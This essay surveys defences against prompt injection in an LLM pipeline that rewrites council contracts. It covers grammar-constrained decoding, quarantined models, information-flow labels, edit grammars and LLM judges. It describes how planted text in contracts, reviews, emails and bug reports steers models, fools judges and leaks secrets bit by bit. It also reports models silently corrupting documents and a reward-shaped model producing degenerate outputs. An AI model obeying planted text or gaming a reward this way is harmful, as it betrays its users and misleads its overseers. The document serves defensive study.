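Many developers write their rules as a *JSON schema*, which specifies the fields of a record and the values each may take. The masking software then turns the schema into a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of coverage. *Declared coverage* means the software accepts the schema without an error. *Empirical coverage* means the outputs seen in testing obeyed the schema. *True coverage* means the software allows exactly the outputs the schema allows.

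The gap between declared and true coverage is the main worry for security. If software accepts a schema but silently ignores one of its rules, the council will believe in a restriction that doesn't exist, whereas a rejected schema alerts the developer to the problem.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared masking with a simple retry loop on 9,558 schemas from real software. In the loop, the model writes freely and an ordinary program checks the result against the schema. If the check fails, the model tries again with the error messages, up to five times. Coverage here is the share of schemas for which the process ended with a valid output.

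| Model and method | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, structured output | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, check and retry | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured output | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, check and retry | 98% | 3.1 s |

Even before retries, the models produced valid output for 86% and 91% of the schemas. Both models now have successors, and vendors may have improved their masking software since, so the exact gap is probably out of date.

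Lee and colleagues attribute the failures partly to rules that a context-free grammar can't express, such as fields that depend on one another, and partly to incomplete software. They also list limits on values, such as a minimum, though a developer can write out a short range of whole numbers by hand, as with the council's 1 to 40. Simple schemas cause little trouble. With GPT-5 nano, structured output covered 97.0% of one easy collection and retrying covered 98.8%. On the most complex schemas from GitHub, structured output covered 9.5% and retrying covered 92.1%.

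These results strongly support checking the finished output, which usually adds one to three seconds per schema, according to the paper's abstract. A council that publishes a few contracts a day can easily wait that long. But the study covers only JSON, which models have seen very often in training. Masking may help more with a format that a council invents itself, because the model is less likely to get it right unaided.

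Retrying creates a small risk that masking avoids. Each failed attempt is free text that the supplier may have influenced, so the pipeline has to discard it without passing it to any component that can take actions. The council can also mask during generation, run the checker afterwards, and publish nothing if the output fails the check.

### Well-formed output can still be wrong

The effect of masking on answer quality depends on what it prevents the model from writing. Hammal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned much worse when told to answer in a fixed format, and worse still when a grammar enforced the format. A model that has to begin its answer with a bracket can't write out its reasoning first.

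Hammal and colleagues prove that ordinary masking doesn't work with a grammar that allows any text followed by an answer in the right form. Any token could be part of the free text, so A always contains the whole vocabulary and the mask blocks nothing except an early ending. Their simplest solution is to run the model twice, first letting it reason freely and then having it continue from its own reasoning with the mask switched on. In the council's pipeline, code should pass on only the masked answer, since the reasoning could repeat whatever the supplier planted.

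A narrow grammar can also improve results. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that models produced JSON matching a required schema more often with a general JSON grammar than with none, and most often with a grammar built from the schema itself. Small models seem to benefit most. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) found that constraints well matched to the task helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also finds that masking removes structural errors but leaves errors of meaning, to an extent that depends on the model's size.

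Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared grammar-constrained decoding with training on the same task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams. The reward combined scores for following 16 drawing rules, being easy to read, and matching a reference diagram. They tested each model with six versions of the reward and two starting points, with the grammar on and off, for a total of 48 configurations.

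The grammar ensured that the output was JSON with the expected main fields. It didn't stop a model from drawing a forbidden arrow between two organisations' parts of a diagram, because a diagram with that arrow is still valid JSON. The grammar had no clear effect on the best-trained models, and it helped weaker ones produce a few more valid diagrams but did not fix their contents. Rombach and colleagues summarise these results without giving figures, so the size of the gain is unknown.

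Training alone had a large effect on validity. Without the grammar, Llama produced 36 valid diagrams from 105 descriptions after learning from examples, and 102 after reinforcement learning with equal weights on the three scores. But when the researchers tripled the weight on Llama's score for following the drawing rules, relative to the other two scores, that score fell from 0.926 to 0.662.

The Qwen results show most clearly why validity isn't enough. In one configuration, invalid diagrams earned zero instead of a penalty of −1. The trained model then produced valid diagrams for 104 of the 105 descriptions, the most in the comparison. All 104 would have passed a check on form, but nearly all had the same simple structure, whatever process the text described. Their readability score was 0.964, up from 0.923 with the penalty, while their match to the reference diagrams fell from 0.567 to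 0.547.

The council's list has the same weakness. Both [4, 12] and [4, 12, 31] satisfy the grammar, so it can't be used to detect that the model left out the penalty clause, or to tell whether sentence 23 or a badly chosen reward caused the omission. Masking guarantees the form of an output, but not its truth or the intent behind it. The guarantee is still valuable because a narrower form limits what a planted sentence can make the model output, but it is weaker wherever the grammar has a *free-text slot*, a field that accepts arbitrary wording.

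### Who writes the grammar

The guarantee also assumes that the supplier has no influence over the grammar. Some pipelines build a new grammar for each job. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) mentions *grammar prompting*, in which a model predicts a grammar from the prompt and the software then enforces it. If that prompt included the contract, sentence 23 could affect the grammar as well as the answer.

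Counting the contract's sentences and setting the upper limit to 40 is fairly safe, since the supplier controls only a number. Copying the parties' names from the contract into a list of permitted values is riskier, because the supplier then writes some of the text that the grammar allows. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) shows that a hostile or ill-chosen grammar can itself weaken a model's refusals. The council's developers should therefore write the grammar themselves and keep the contract's wording out of it.

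## Limiting what the reading model can pass on

The council's list of sentence numbers, such as [4, 12, 31], can safely be passed to almost any program. Sentence 23 may have influenced which numbers the generator chose, but a program that takes numbers as input won't treat them as a request to open a file. A grammar becomes a security boundary when a developer places it between the model that reads the contract and whatever acts on its output.

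Security researchers call the reading model a *quarantined model* if it has no tools and cannot choose actions. A *privileged model* plans or acts, and never reads untrusted text directly. In the strictest arrangement, the privileged model receives only an *opaque variable*, a name that stands for the quarantined model's answer, and uses it to pass the answer on without seeing the contents. This works if the council wants a summary of the contract emailed to a named officer, but not if the contract should go to the legal team only when it has a penalty clause, because the privileged model would need that information to decide whether to send it.

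Such cases are common in some kinds of work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classifies the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for testing agents, by whether the right next action depends on what the agent has read. It did in more than 40% of the banking and chat tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks.

The reading model therefore has to pass something on, and the form of what it passes determines whether ordinary code can check it. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a study of attacks between apps inside ChatGPT, compares messages between programs in an ordinary operating system with messages between LLMs. Programs exchange typed messages, so ordinary code can enforce a rule about them with the same result every time, whereas LLMs exchange prose, and only another LLM can judge what it means. The study cites a finding that no known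 defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple", whereas blocking one type of message is trivial.

### One bit or a whole string

Costa and colleagues built this distinction into FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks where an agent's data came from. Every piece of data has a label, in the simplest case trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy, which might forbid a payment if untrusted text influenced the decision to pay.

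On its own, this rule is too strict for the legal-team example. The answer to "Does this contract have a penalty clause?" comes from the supplier's text, so it is untrusted, and so is any decision based on it. FIDES therefore adds a second label for the type of the value, and puts the types in order:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A *bool* is true or false, an *enum* is one value from a fixed list, and a *string* is any text. The symbol ⊑ means "carries no more information than". The types form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two types have a lowest type that is at least as high as both. When a program combines two values, the result has that type, so a bool combined with a string counts as a string.

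The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ records trust and μ records type. A policy can accept an untrusted boolean, (U, bool), for an important action and refuse an untrusted string, (U, string), because an outsider can convey at most one bit through the boolean. Constrained decoding makes the type label reliable, since the quarantined model cannot return a sentence where the grammar allows only true or false.

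Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and, if one of them proposes a meeting, put it in the calendar. FIDES handles this in five steps:

1. The privileged model fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in variables it cannot read.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them proposes a meeting, and allows only true or false as the answer.
3. It reads that one value.
4. If the value is true, it asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into another variable.
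5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Whoever wrote the emails can decide whether a meeting appears and what the entry says. They can't make the agent forward the mailbox, because the privileged model receives only a single true or false from them. Costa and colleagues also suggest an enum for step 2, with values such as schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. That makes the agent more useful but lets the sender influence which of the three actions it takes.

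An untrusted bit can still be wrong after the policy accepts it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for describing such agents, in which a program can *endorse* a value, changing its label from untrusted to trusted without changing the value itself. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, the value stays untrusted, so the supplier of that data can't get a value relabelled by steering the program there.

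### What the tests of FIDES measured

Costa and colleagues paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with the attacks from the same simulated setting, 36 in all. With GPT-4o, an older model, attacks on a basic agent succeeded in 152 pairs. Attacks on FIDES succeeded in 21 pairs with its policies off and in none with them on. With the policies applied to both agents, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent.

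These results don't test the lattice rule, because the researchers left constrained decoding out of the evaluation after finding that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The zero also excludes some attacks that the benchmark recorded as successful. In some of these, planted text changed the wording of an output without changing which tools the agent called or leaking anything. That exclusion is sensible for a system that guards actions, but it leaves out the attack that matters most to the council. Costa and colleagues mention that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the text of a message to be trusted, but no rewrite of a supplier's contract could pass it.

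*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) later compared its own defence with FIDES. On six benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Terra, FIDES cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 8.2%, but it completed fewer legitimate tasks than the paper's threshold required. The attack success rate fell from 23.1% to zero on a benchmark about leaks between agents, but only from 44.6% to 39.3% on Agent Security Bench. Part of the difference may be that Agent Security Bench includes attacks in the user's own message, which FIDES treats as trusted. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type labels either.

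### Counting what a grammar lets through

The ordering of types can be turned into a number. If a grammar G admits N different complete strings, its *capacity* is

C(G) = log₂ N bits.

A bool has a capacity of 1 bit, and an enum with three values has about 1.6. The council's list of sentence numbers can include or omit each of the 40 sentences, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible lists and the capacity is 40 bits. If a grammar allows strings of any length, N is infinite and so is the capacity.

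Capacity is an upper limit, which assumes that the supplier can make the generator return any string the grammar allows. A generator that usually ignores sentence 23 gives the supplier much less control, but the limit still applies if an adaptive attack defeats the generator's training.

The capacities of separate answers also add up. If the privileged model asks 40 yes-or-no questions about the contract, the answers can carry 40 bits in total, as many as the list. A policy that accepts one untrusted bit at a time therefore needs to limit the number of questions, or the privileged model could receive a whole message through repeated answers.

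The same arithmetic applies to secrets going out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent whose quarantined model reads private notes together with an outsider's email. The agent labels the model's answer private and won't send it, but its plan is to send the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on that answer. Neither number is private, but an outsider who knows the plan learns one bit of the notes from which number arrives. FIDES has the same gap, as its designers acknowledge, because it restricts the data in a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of call. Leaking one bit is often tolerable, but less so if the outsider can send a thousand emails and learn a bit from each.

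### Values that cannot contain an instruction

The most direct test of typed answers comes from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They note that FIDES proposed passing bools and enums to the planner but never evaluated the idea. Their quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, bools, and enums whose values the developer has vetted. It may also combine several of these in a record they call a *handoff*. Structured output enforces the format, and the quarantined model can pass free text only in an opaque variable.

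Costa and colleagues reason about capacity, counting how much an outsider can influence. Jacob and colleagues argue instead that a number or a vetted phrase cannot express a new instruction, however many bits it has. They tested three agents, each with and without the defence.

In the shopping task, the agent searches an existing test site of about 1.2 million products for one that fits a request. The site had no customer reviews, so the researchers generated them and planted text in one review of the right product to stop the agent from buying it. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review separately and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for the review's relevance. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

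A calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to extract the user's private appointments. The quarantined model turns the emails into a list of suggested times, which must come from the week's fixed one-hour slots. The meeting description goes straight into the calendar through an opaque variable, so the privileged model never reads it.

**Bug fixing.** The agent repairs software after reading a public bug report that contains a planted request to create an unrelated file. This handoff is much larger:

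- a category of bug from a fixed list
- an estimate of how big the repair will be
- a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a role

A planning model that hasn't read the report uses the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one plan, but may return only that plan's number.

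| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not reduce performance where a few numbers contained everything the agent needed. The bug-fixing agent, however, had about a third fewer successes with the defence in place, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. A contract is probably more like a bug report than a meeting time, since much of its content lies in conditions and exceptions that a list of categories won't capture.

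The zeros were measured against fixed attack texts, but an adaptive attacker shouldn't do much better at giving the privileged model instructions, because the handoff has no field to put them in. That argument depends on the limits the developer sets. A 64-bit integer can encode eight characters of text, and a long list of integers can encode a paragraph, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. Enums need limits too. If an enum contained 1,000 common words, all of them vetted, and the grammar allowed 20 in a row, the handoff could carry about 199 bits, and the words could spell out an instruction.

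Jacob and colleagues also exclude misleading data from their threat model. A planted review can claim that the product broke after a day without containing any instruction. The quarantined model will correctly give it a support score near 0, and the defence will have worked as designed.

The median limits the damage from one such review. If five honest reviews score 2, 6, 7, 9 and 9, the median is 7, and adding a planted 0 lowers it to 6.5. Five planted zeros would lower it to 1. The council doesn't have this protection, because the contract has only one penalty clause and there are no independent copies to outweigh a false account of it. If the supplier writes that the clause has lapsed, the quarantined model may answer "no penalty clause" in a valid handoff, in which case the legal team will never see the contract.

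### Editing instead of rewriting

Another program can act on a contract using only numbers and categories, but residents need sentences. An *edit grammar* is a compromise that restricts the reading model's output to operations on the document, such as "delete sentence 12", which ordinary code carries out. Each operation needs an *anchor*, which identifies the part of the document to change.

*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete edit languages so far, designed for agents to tidy up their own working history. The software divides the history into blocks and gives each one an address made of two special tokens, which is enough for 1,024 blocks. The agent can drop blocks, rewrite one or append a new one. A marker locks blocks that must not change, such as the agent's standing instructions. At the end of each turn, the software checks every address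 and lock before it applies the edits. In tests on programming and command-line tasks, 99.1% of about 73,000 edits ran as written.

An address in this system always refers to the same block, even after the agent has dropped others. Sentences in a contract should also keep their numbers. If they were renumbered after every deletion, removing sentence 12 would turn sentence 32, the penalty clause, into sentence 31, and an edit meant for it would change the next sentence instead. The council's code should number the original sentences once and apply every edit to those numbers.

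A developer could also have the generator show where an edit goes by quoting a few words from the passage to be changed. But the supplier writes the document and could repeat those words elsewhere, so the code would have to reject any quotation that matches more than one place.

Most edit languages were built for accuracy or convenience, which affects how they handle mistakes. Deng and colleagues' system creates a new block when the agent tries to rewrite one that no longer exists, so that the agent's text isn't lost. This is helpful in an agent's notes, but in a published contract it would allow an invalid edit to add a paragraph. The system's rewrite and append operations also accept any wording, so the grammar controls where the agent writes but not what it writes.

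*MOSCOPT* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses an even smaller edit language to improve the written strategies that guide an agent. Its only operations are adding a span of text at a given position and deleting a span. These can turn any document into any other, so an edit language with few operations can still be as permissive as free prose.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, take the opposite approach with FineEdit, an editing model that writes out the whole edited text. They checked their training data with a standard program that compared the original with the edited version and labelled each part as replaced, deleted, inserted or unchanged, with line numbers. The comparison can describe any change, so it doesn't restrict what a model writes. A council could still use it to reject a rewrite that deletes a protected line. But a plain-language version changes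 nearly every sentence, so the comparison would show some 40 replacements and little to distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

### The contract in bits

An edit grammar can act as a security boundary only if it restricts the new wording as well as its position. Suppose the council's lawyers approve five plain-language sentences for common contract terms, such as "The supplier pays the council for each week it delivers late". The grammar requires the generator to make exactly one choice for each of the 40 numbered sentences, in order: keep it, delete it or replace it with one of the five.

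That gives 7 options per sentence and a capacity of

40 × log₂ 7 ≈ 112 bits.

Now suppose the lawyers add one free-text slot of 30 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the slot alone has a capacity of

30 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 498 bits.

A single slot about as long as one sentence therefore has more than four times the capacity of all 40 choices combined. Most of the strings it allows are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many for a lawyer to vet. Giving every sentence its own slot would bring the total to nearly 20,000 bits. An ordinary plain-language rewrite needs roughly that much, because five stock sentences can't make a real contract readable.

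The slot is less dangerous if no other component treats its text as an instruction. The council's code can place the text on the page through an opaque variable, without showing it to a model that can send mail or open files. The supplier then cannot use the text to trigger those actions, but residents still read whatever the slot contains.

Tying each slot to a numbered sentence also limits where damage can occur, since an edit to sentence 12 can't erase sentence 31. But the edit can still add a statement that sentence 31 no longer applies, which fits easily within 30 tokens.

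The grammar should also let the generator decline to choose. *SPA* (2026), another system with a quarantined model, instructs that model to return an explicit failure value, if the schema has one, when it can't complete a request. An eighth option, "refer to an officer", would raise the contract's capacity from 112 to 120 bits. The increase is worth accepting because a generator with no suitable option would otherwise have to pick a wrong one. The supplier could use the option to waste an officer's time, but the officer would then be looking at the contract.

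### One deletion is enough

Counting bits can give a false sense of safety. The supplier doesn't need 112 bits, or even two, to get sentence 31 removed, because "delete sentence 31" is an allowed edit.

Capacity measures how many different outputs an attacker could choose from, but the harm depends on the worst of them. If a grammar only lets the generator keep or delete the penalty clause, its capacity is 1 bit, which a FIDES policy might accept for an important action. Yet that bit decides whether the attack succeeds. A generator with a 498-bit slot might use it to add a clumsy but accurate sentence about delivery times.

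Payments have the same problem. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a bill containing planted text meant to make an agent send money to the attacker. A list of approved accounts blocks payments to strangers, but an injection could still make the agent pay an approved biller twice, because the list permits each payment individually.

Vetting the options one by one therefore isn't enough for contracts either. Even if the lawyers are right that all five replacement sentences are clear and harmless, the generator could replace the penalty clause with an approved sentence about delivery hours, and the published version would be missing the penalty. A small capacity is most useful where the worst permitted value is tolerable, such as an inconvenient meeting time. Where it isn't tolerable, the developer has to remove the dangerous options.

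### Locking, keeping and copying

The table shows several ways the council could do that. Each row makes one change to the 112-bit grammar, except the row for copying, which replaces the grammar. The copying row assumes that every sentence has 20 words.

| What the generator may do | Capacity | What could still remove the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, delete or replace any sentence | 112 bits | One deletion |
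| The same, with sentence 31 locked | 109 bits | Nothing directly, but other edits could change its meaning |
| Keep or replace, with no deletion | 103 bits | An unrelated approved sentence in its place |
| Copy one unbroken run of words from each sentence | 309 bits | A fragment that leaves out the payment |

Locking sentence 31 gives the best protection but lowers the capacity by less than 3 bits, which again shows that the total is a poor measure of harm. To lock it, the grammar allows only "keep" for that sentence. The clause then stays in legal language, which is a drawback for residents who struggle with it, but the council could print an explanation beside it as long as the original remains.

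Deciding what to lock is difficult. In Deng and colleagues' setting, the developers know which block holds the agent's instructions, but the council has to find the penalty clause in each new contract. A model could look for it, but that model would also read sentence 23. Staff could mark the clause by hand, or code could lock every sentence that mentions a sum of money or contains "must" or "shall". A rule this broad will lock many harmless sentences, but each mistake only leaves a sentence harder to read than it could be. The supplier could still try to draft an obligation that the rule misses.

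Locked words can also change meaning when other sentences are edited. If sentence 3 defines "late" as more than ten days after the agreed date, deleting it changes when the penalty applies. The council would need to lock the definitions too.

Banning deletion removes the need to identify important clauses, because every sentence has to produce something in the output. But replacing a clause can remove its content just as deletion does, as with the sentence about delivery hours. A free-text slot makes this easier, since the generator can fill it with a few empty words. The ban is therefore much weaker on its own than it sounds. It works better if each approved sentence can be used only for the type of clause it describes, though someone then has to identify the clause types.

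Another option is to let the generator only copy text. It returns the positions of the first and last words of a run within a sentence, and code copies that run. A 20-word sentence has 210 possible runs, so choosing one from each of 40 such sentences can pass on 40 × log₂ 210, or about 309 bits. That is nearly three times the capacity of the approved-sentence grammar, but the generator can't invent a sum of money or add a false statement in its own words.

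A reading model that can only copy text can still mislead by leaving things out. It could drop the exception from "The supplier pays £500 a week if it delivers late, unless the council caused the delay", or copy only the opening words of a longer penalty clause. Copying also doesn't stop the model from passing on lies that the supplier wrote into the contract, and it can shorten legal language but not explain it.

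Copying only values is safer. The lawyers could approve "The supplier pays the council [amount] for each week it delivers late", and code could fill in the amount from the sentence being replaced. If the amount could instead come from anywhere in the contract, the supplier could write "£1" in an unrelated clause and hope that the generator selected it.

### Limiting what the generator reads

Another restriction comes from Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, whose quarantined model reads each review separately, so that a planted review can change its own scores but not those of other reviews. The council could give the generator one sentence at a time in the same way. The generator would then edit sentence 31 without seeing sentence 23, so the supplier would have to tamper with the penalty clause itself to influence that edit.

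This requires more model calls, and legal sentences often depend on one another. For example, "The sum in clause 12 is payable on the same terms" can't be fully understood alone. The council could also supply the definitions and cross-referenced clauses, but each addition gives the supplier another place to plant text. *APPA* (2026) describes a way to keep such readings separate within a single agent. The agent creates a temporary branch to read untrusted data, the branch returns an answer with a restricted shape, and the main agent continues without the data in its context. In the contract pipeline, each sentence could have its own branch and return one legal edit.

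The design of the bug-fixing agent could also produce more natural wording than a list of five sentences. A quarantined model would turn the penalty clause into a record with restricted fields for the clause type, amount and period. A second model, which never reads the contract, would write several plain-language versions from that record. The quarantined model could compare these versions with the original clause and return the number of the best one. With three versions, that choice carries only about 1.6 bits, and none of the supplier's wording appears in the rewritten document.

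The second model might still omit something or write a false sentence on its own, and sentence 23 might have caused the first model to get the record wrong. The bug-fixing agent's drop from 68.3% to 45.0% also suggests that a record can lose a lot of information. If the record has no field for an exception, none of the candidates can include it, so the council would have to add fields for the exceptions its contracts use or leave those clauses in their original wording.

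## Checking the rewrite before it is released

The generator can return a valid set of edits, or a fluent page of prose, that leaves out the penalty clause, so the council has to check the finished rewrite before releasing it.

The council would have to check its rewrites even if every supplier were honest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields with 19 models. The best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Those models now have successors, and the council rewrites each contract once instead of 20 times, so it should corrupt far less. But the errors in the study were sparse, severe and silent, and a missing penalty clause would be an error of that kind.

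A program that checks only the form of the output is very hard to mislead, but it misses most of what matters to residents. A language model that reads both documents can detect much more, but the supplier can mislead it much more easily.

| Verifier | What it receives | What it returns | What sentence 23 can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or schema check | The rewrite | Valid or invalid | Nothing directly |
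| Comparison of facts and locked wording | Contract and rewrite | Lists of missing and added items | Supply decoy figures or names |
| Entailment model | One passage from each | A label and a probability | Mislead it, if the passage includes the sentence |
| LLM judge | Contract, rewrite and instructions | Any verdict, with reasons | Mislead it or give it instructions |

### Parsers and schema checks

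A parser is ordinary code, so no wording in the contract can make it accept an invalid file. It can reject a rewrite that contains a script or lacks a required field, but it does not compare the rewrite with the contract. If the generator returns free prose, the parser will accept a page that has lost one of its 40 sentences. If the grammar requires one edit for every numbered sentence, the parser will reject a list that skips sentence 31, but it will accept the edit "delete sentence 31".

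### Comparing facts and locked wording

Code that also has the contract can look for particular content. It extracts every sum of money, date, name and link from both documents, puts them in a standard form so that "£1,000" matches "1,000 pounds", and produces two lists:

- missing = items in the contract that are not in the rewrite
- added = items in the rewrite that are not in the contract

Suppose sentence 31 sets the penalty at £500 a week. If the rewrite drops the clause, £500 goes on the missing list and the council can reject the rewrite. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, illustrates omission with a maximum coverage amount that appears in the original clause but not in the simplified one. Comparing the amounts in the two versions is well suited to catching that sort of error. For a locked clause, the code only has to confirm that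 the exact words are still there.

Checking that every figure in the original contract also appears in the rewrite fails if a clause has no figure of its own, as in "The supplier pays the charge in Schedule 2". It also fails to protect a clause such as "The supplier pays the council £500 a week for late delivery" if £500 appears somewhere else in the contract, which the supplier can arrange. Comparing each sentence with its own replacement, instead of comparing whole documents, prevents this. However, "The council pays the supplier £500 a week for late delivery" would still pass, even though it reverses who pays, because the figure and both parties are present. The check will also raise false alarms, for example when the generator turns "28 days" into "four weeks".

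Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, describe a service that tidies up users' prompts before a small model answers them. It checks that names, numbers and quotations survive each edit, and it also limits the overall amount of change. *Drift* is

D(x, x′) = 1 − sim(x, x′),

where sim measures how much wording the original *x* shares with the edited version *x′*. The service rejects an edit if the drift is too high or the new text is more than 2.4 times as long as the old. These limits suit a service that mostly corrects typing errors. A drift limit loose enough to allow a plain-language version would also allow one deletion, and a limit on growth won't catch a text that gets shorter.

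Shared wording is a poor guide to accuracy in plain-language work generally. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that scores based on shared word sequences correlated poorly with human judgements of both the simplicity and the accuracy of automatically rewritten medical abstracts. Two measures designed for text simplification did worst.

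This weakens the evidence for giving the missing list back to the model so that it can restore what it dropped. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) looks for names and words that a simplified medical text has lost, then has the model rewrite the text to include them. It judges the result partly by counting words shared with the original, assuming that a more similar text is more complete. Putting missing words back raises that count almost automatically, whether or not the reader gets the missing information. An officer can still use the list to go straight to the sentence where £500 used to be.

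### Testing meaning in both directions

An *entailment model* receives two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second. It usually returns one of three labels (implied, contradicted or neither) and a probability.

The order of the passages determines which errors the model can catch. If the council asks whether the contract implies each sentence of the rewrite, the model should flag invented promises. It won't flag the missing penalty clause, because the contract implies every sentence that remains. The council also has to ask whether the rewrite implies each sentence of the contract. The model should then flag sentence 31, because nothing in the rewrite implies that the supplier pays £500 a week.

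The reverse test also catches softened wording. "The supplier may have to pay for late delivery" follows from the original clause, so it passes the forward test, but it fails the reverse test because it doesn't imply that the supplier must pay. Every simplification loses something, so a strict reverse test will also flag the removal of legal padding that the generator was right to cut.

Softened wording can also affect the probabilities. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had 11 open models decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim, before and after an LLM rewrote the claim. Most models' accuracy hardly changed. But when the LLM rewrote false claims in a cautious tone, every model gave them a higher probability of being supported, by 0.024 to 0.09 on average. A council that accepts any sentence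 above a fixed probability would let through a few more errors from a generator that hedges. The study had no attacker, and part of the shift may be correct, since a cautious claim is easier to support and human annotators thought that about 18% of a sample of the rewrites had changed the meaning.

Another option, which takes less compute, is a similarity model. It turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained one to be more sensitive to facts. Experts gave one summary of a football story full marks for consistency, but the training lowered its similarity score from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out some details. That is a fault in a judge of summaries, but the council would want omissions to lower a rewrite's score. More worryingly, the training raised the score from 0.41 to 0.89 for a summary that had the right names but made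 false claims about one of the players. A rewrite that reverses who pays the penalty could well get a high score for the same reason.

If the council gives an entailment model only sentence 31 and its replacement, the model never receives sentence 23. A small model trained only to produce labels is also unlikely to carry out a request, although misleading wording in the passage can still cause a wrong label.

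### A second language model as judge

An LLM judge can apply an instruction such as "reject the rewrite if any obligation is missing or changed". It could detect that the rewrite has swapped who pays whom, or that deleting a definition has changed when a delivery counts as late. But LLM judges are particularly bad at detecting missing text.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though the deletions were simple. Newer models have probably improved, but *AbsenceBench* warns that a model could solve its test and still miss subtler omissions.

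*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness with AI-written clinical notes. A panel re-examined errors that judges had reported and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions. (These are shares of reported errors, not of all the errors in the notes.) A false statement gives the judge something to quote, whereas an omission leaves no tokens for the model to attend to. *AbsenceBench* recovered much of the lost performance by inserting a marker at every gap. The clinical study objects that a real judge can't have such markers, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

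The council can avoid this objection because its code has numbered the contract's sentences. If the generator returns one edit per sentence, the code can put each original sentence beside its replacement in a table of 40 rows, and write "no replacement" beside sentence 31. The judge then decides row by row whether the replacement keeps the obligation. If the generator returned free prose instead, it would have to list which original sentences each new sentence covers, and that list could be wrong.

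The judge's instructions also greatly affect how many errors it catches. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in chains of reasoning. The models detected 31% of missing premises with a general instruction and 79% when the instruction listed the types of error to look for. They wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains in both cases. With an instruction aimed specifically at omissions, they detected 90% of missing premises but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

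If these rates held for contracts and 5 rewrites in every 100 lost a clause, the general instruction would catch one or two of the five and the list of error types would catch about four. Each would also raise 19 false alarms. The omission instruction would catch four or five, but with about 48 false alarms. A council whose staff already read every rewrite could accept 48 false alarms, but one that bought the tool to save staff time probably couldn't.

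### When the document injects the judge

A judge that compares the two documents has to read sentence 23. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM judges, text planted in the material under review can reliably raise a judge's scores, and an attacker can develop that text on a small model and then use it against a larger one. The supplier can attack only through the reviewed text. In one comparison that the survey cites, covering five models and four tasks, such attacks still worked, but their success rate was on average 15 percentage points lower than that of attacks on the judge's own instructions.

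*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes planted commands from planted content that changes the judge's assessment without giving a command. Filters recognise commands by their wording, so they can miss this content. If the supplier writes that the penalty clause has lapsed, a filter finds no command, and the judge has a plausible reason to approve deleting the clause. Each of the individual defences the paper tested let a significant share of attacks through.

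*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers applicants who might plant text in their own proposals. Its method converts each proposal to a standard form before the model reads it, which removes some ways of hiding text in formatting and unusual characters, and makes suspected injections part of the evaluation. The council should do both, but sentence 23 would survive the conversion if the supplier wrote it in ordinary words.

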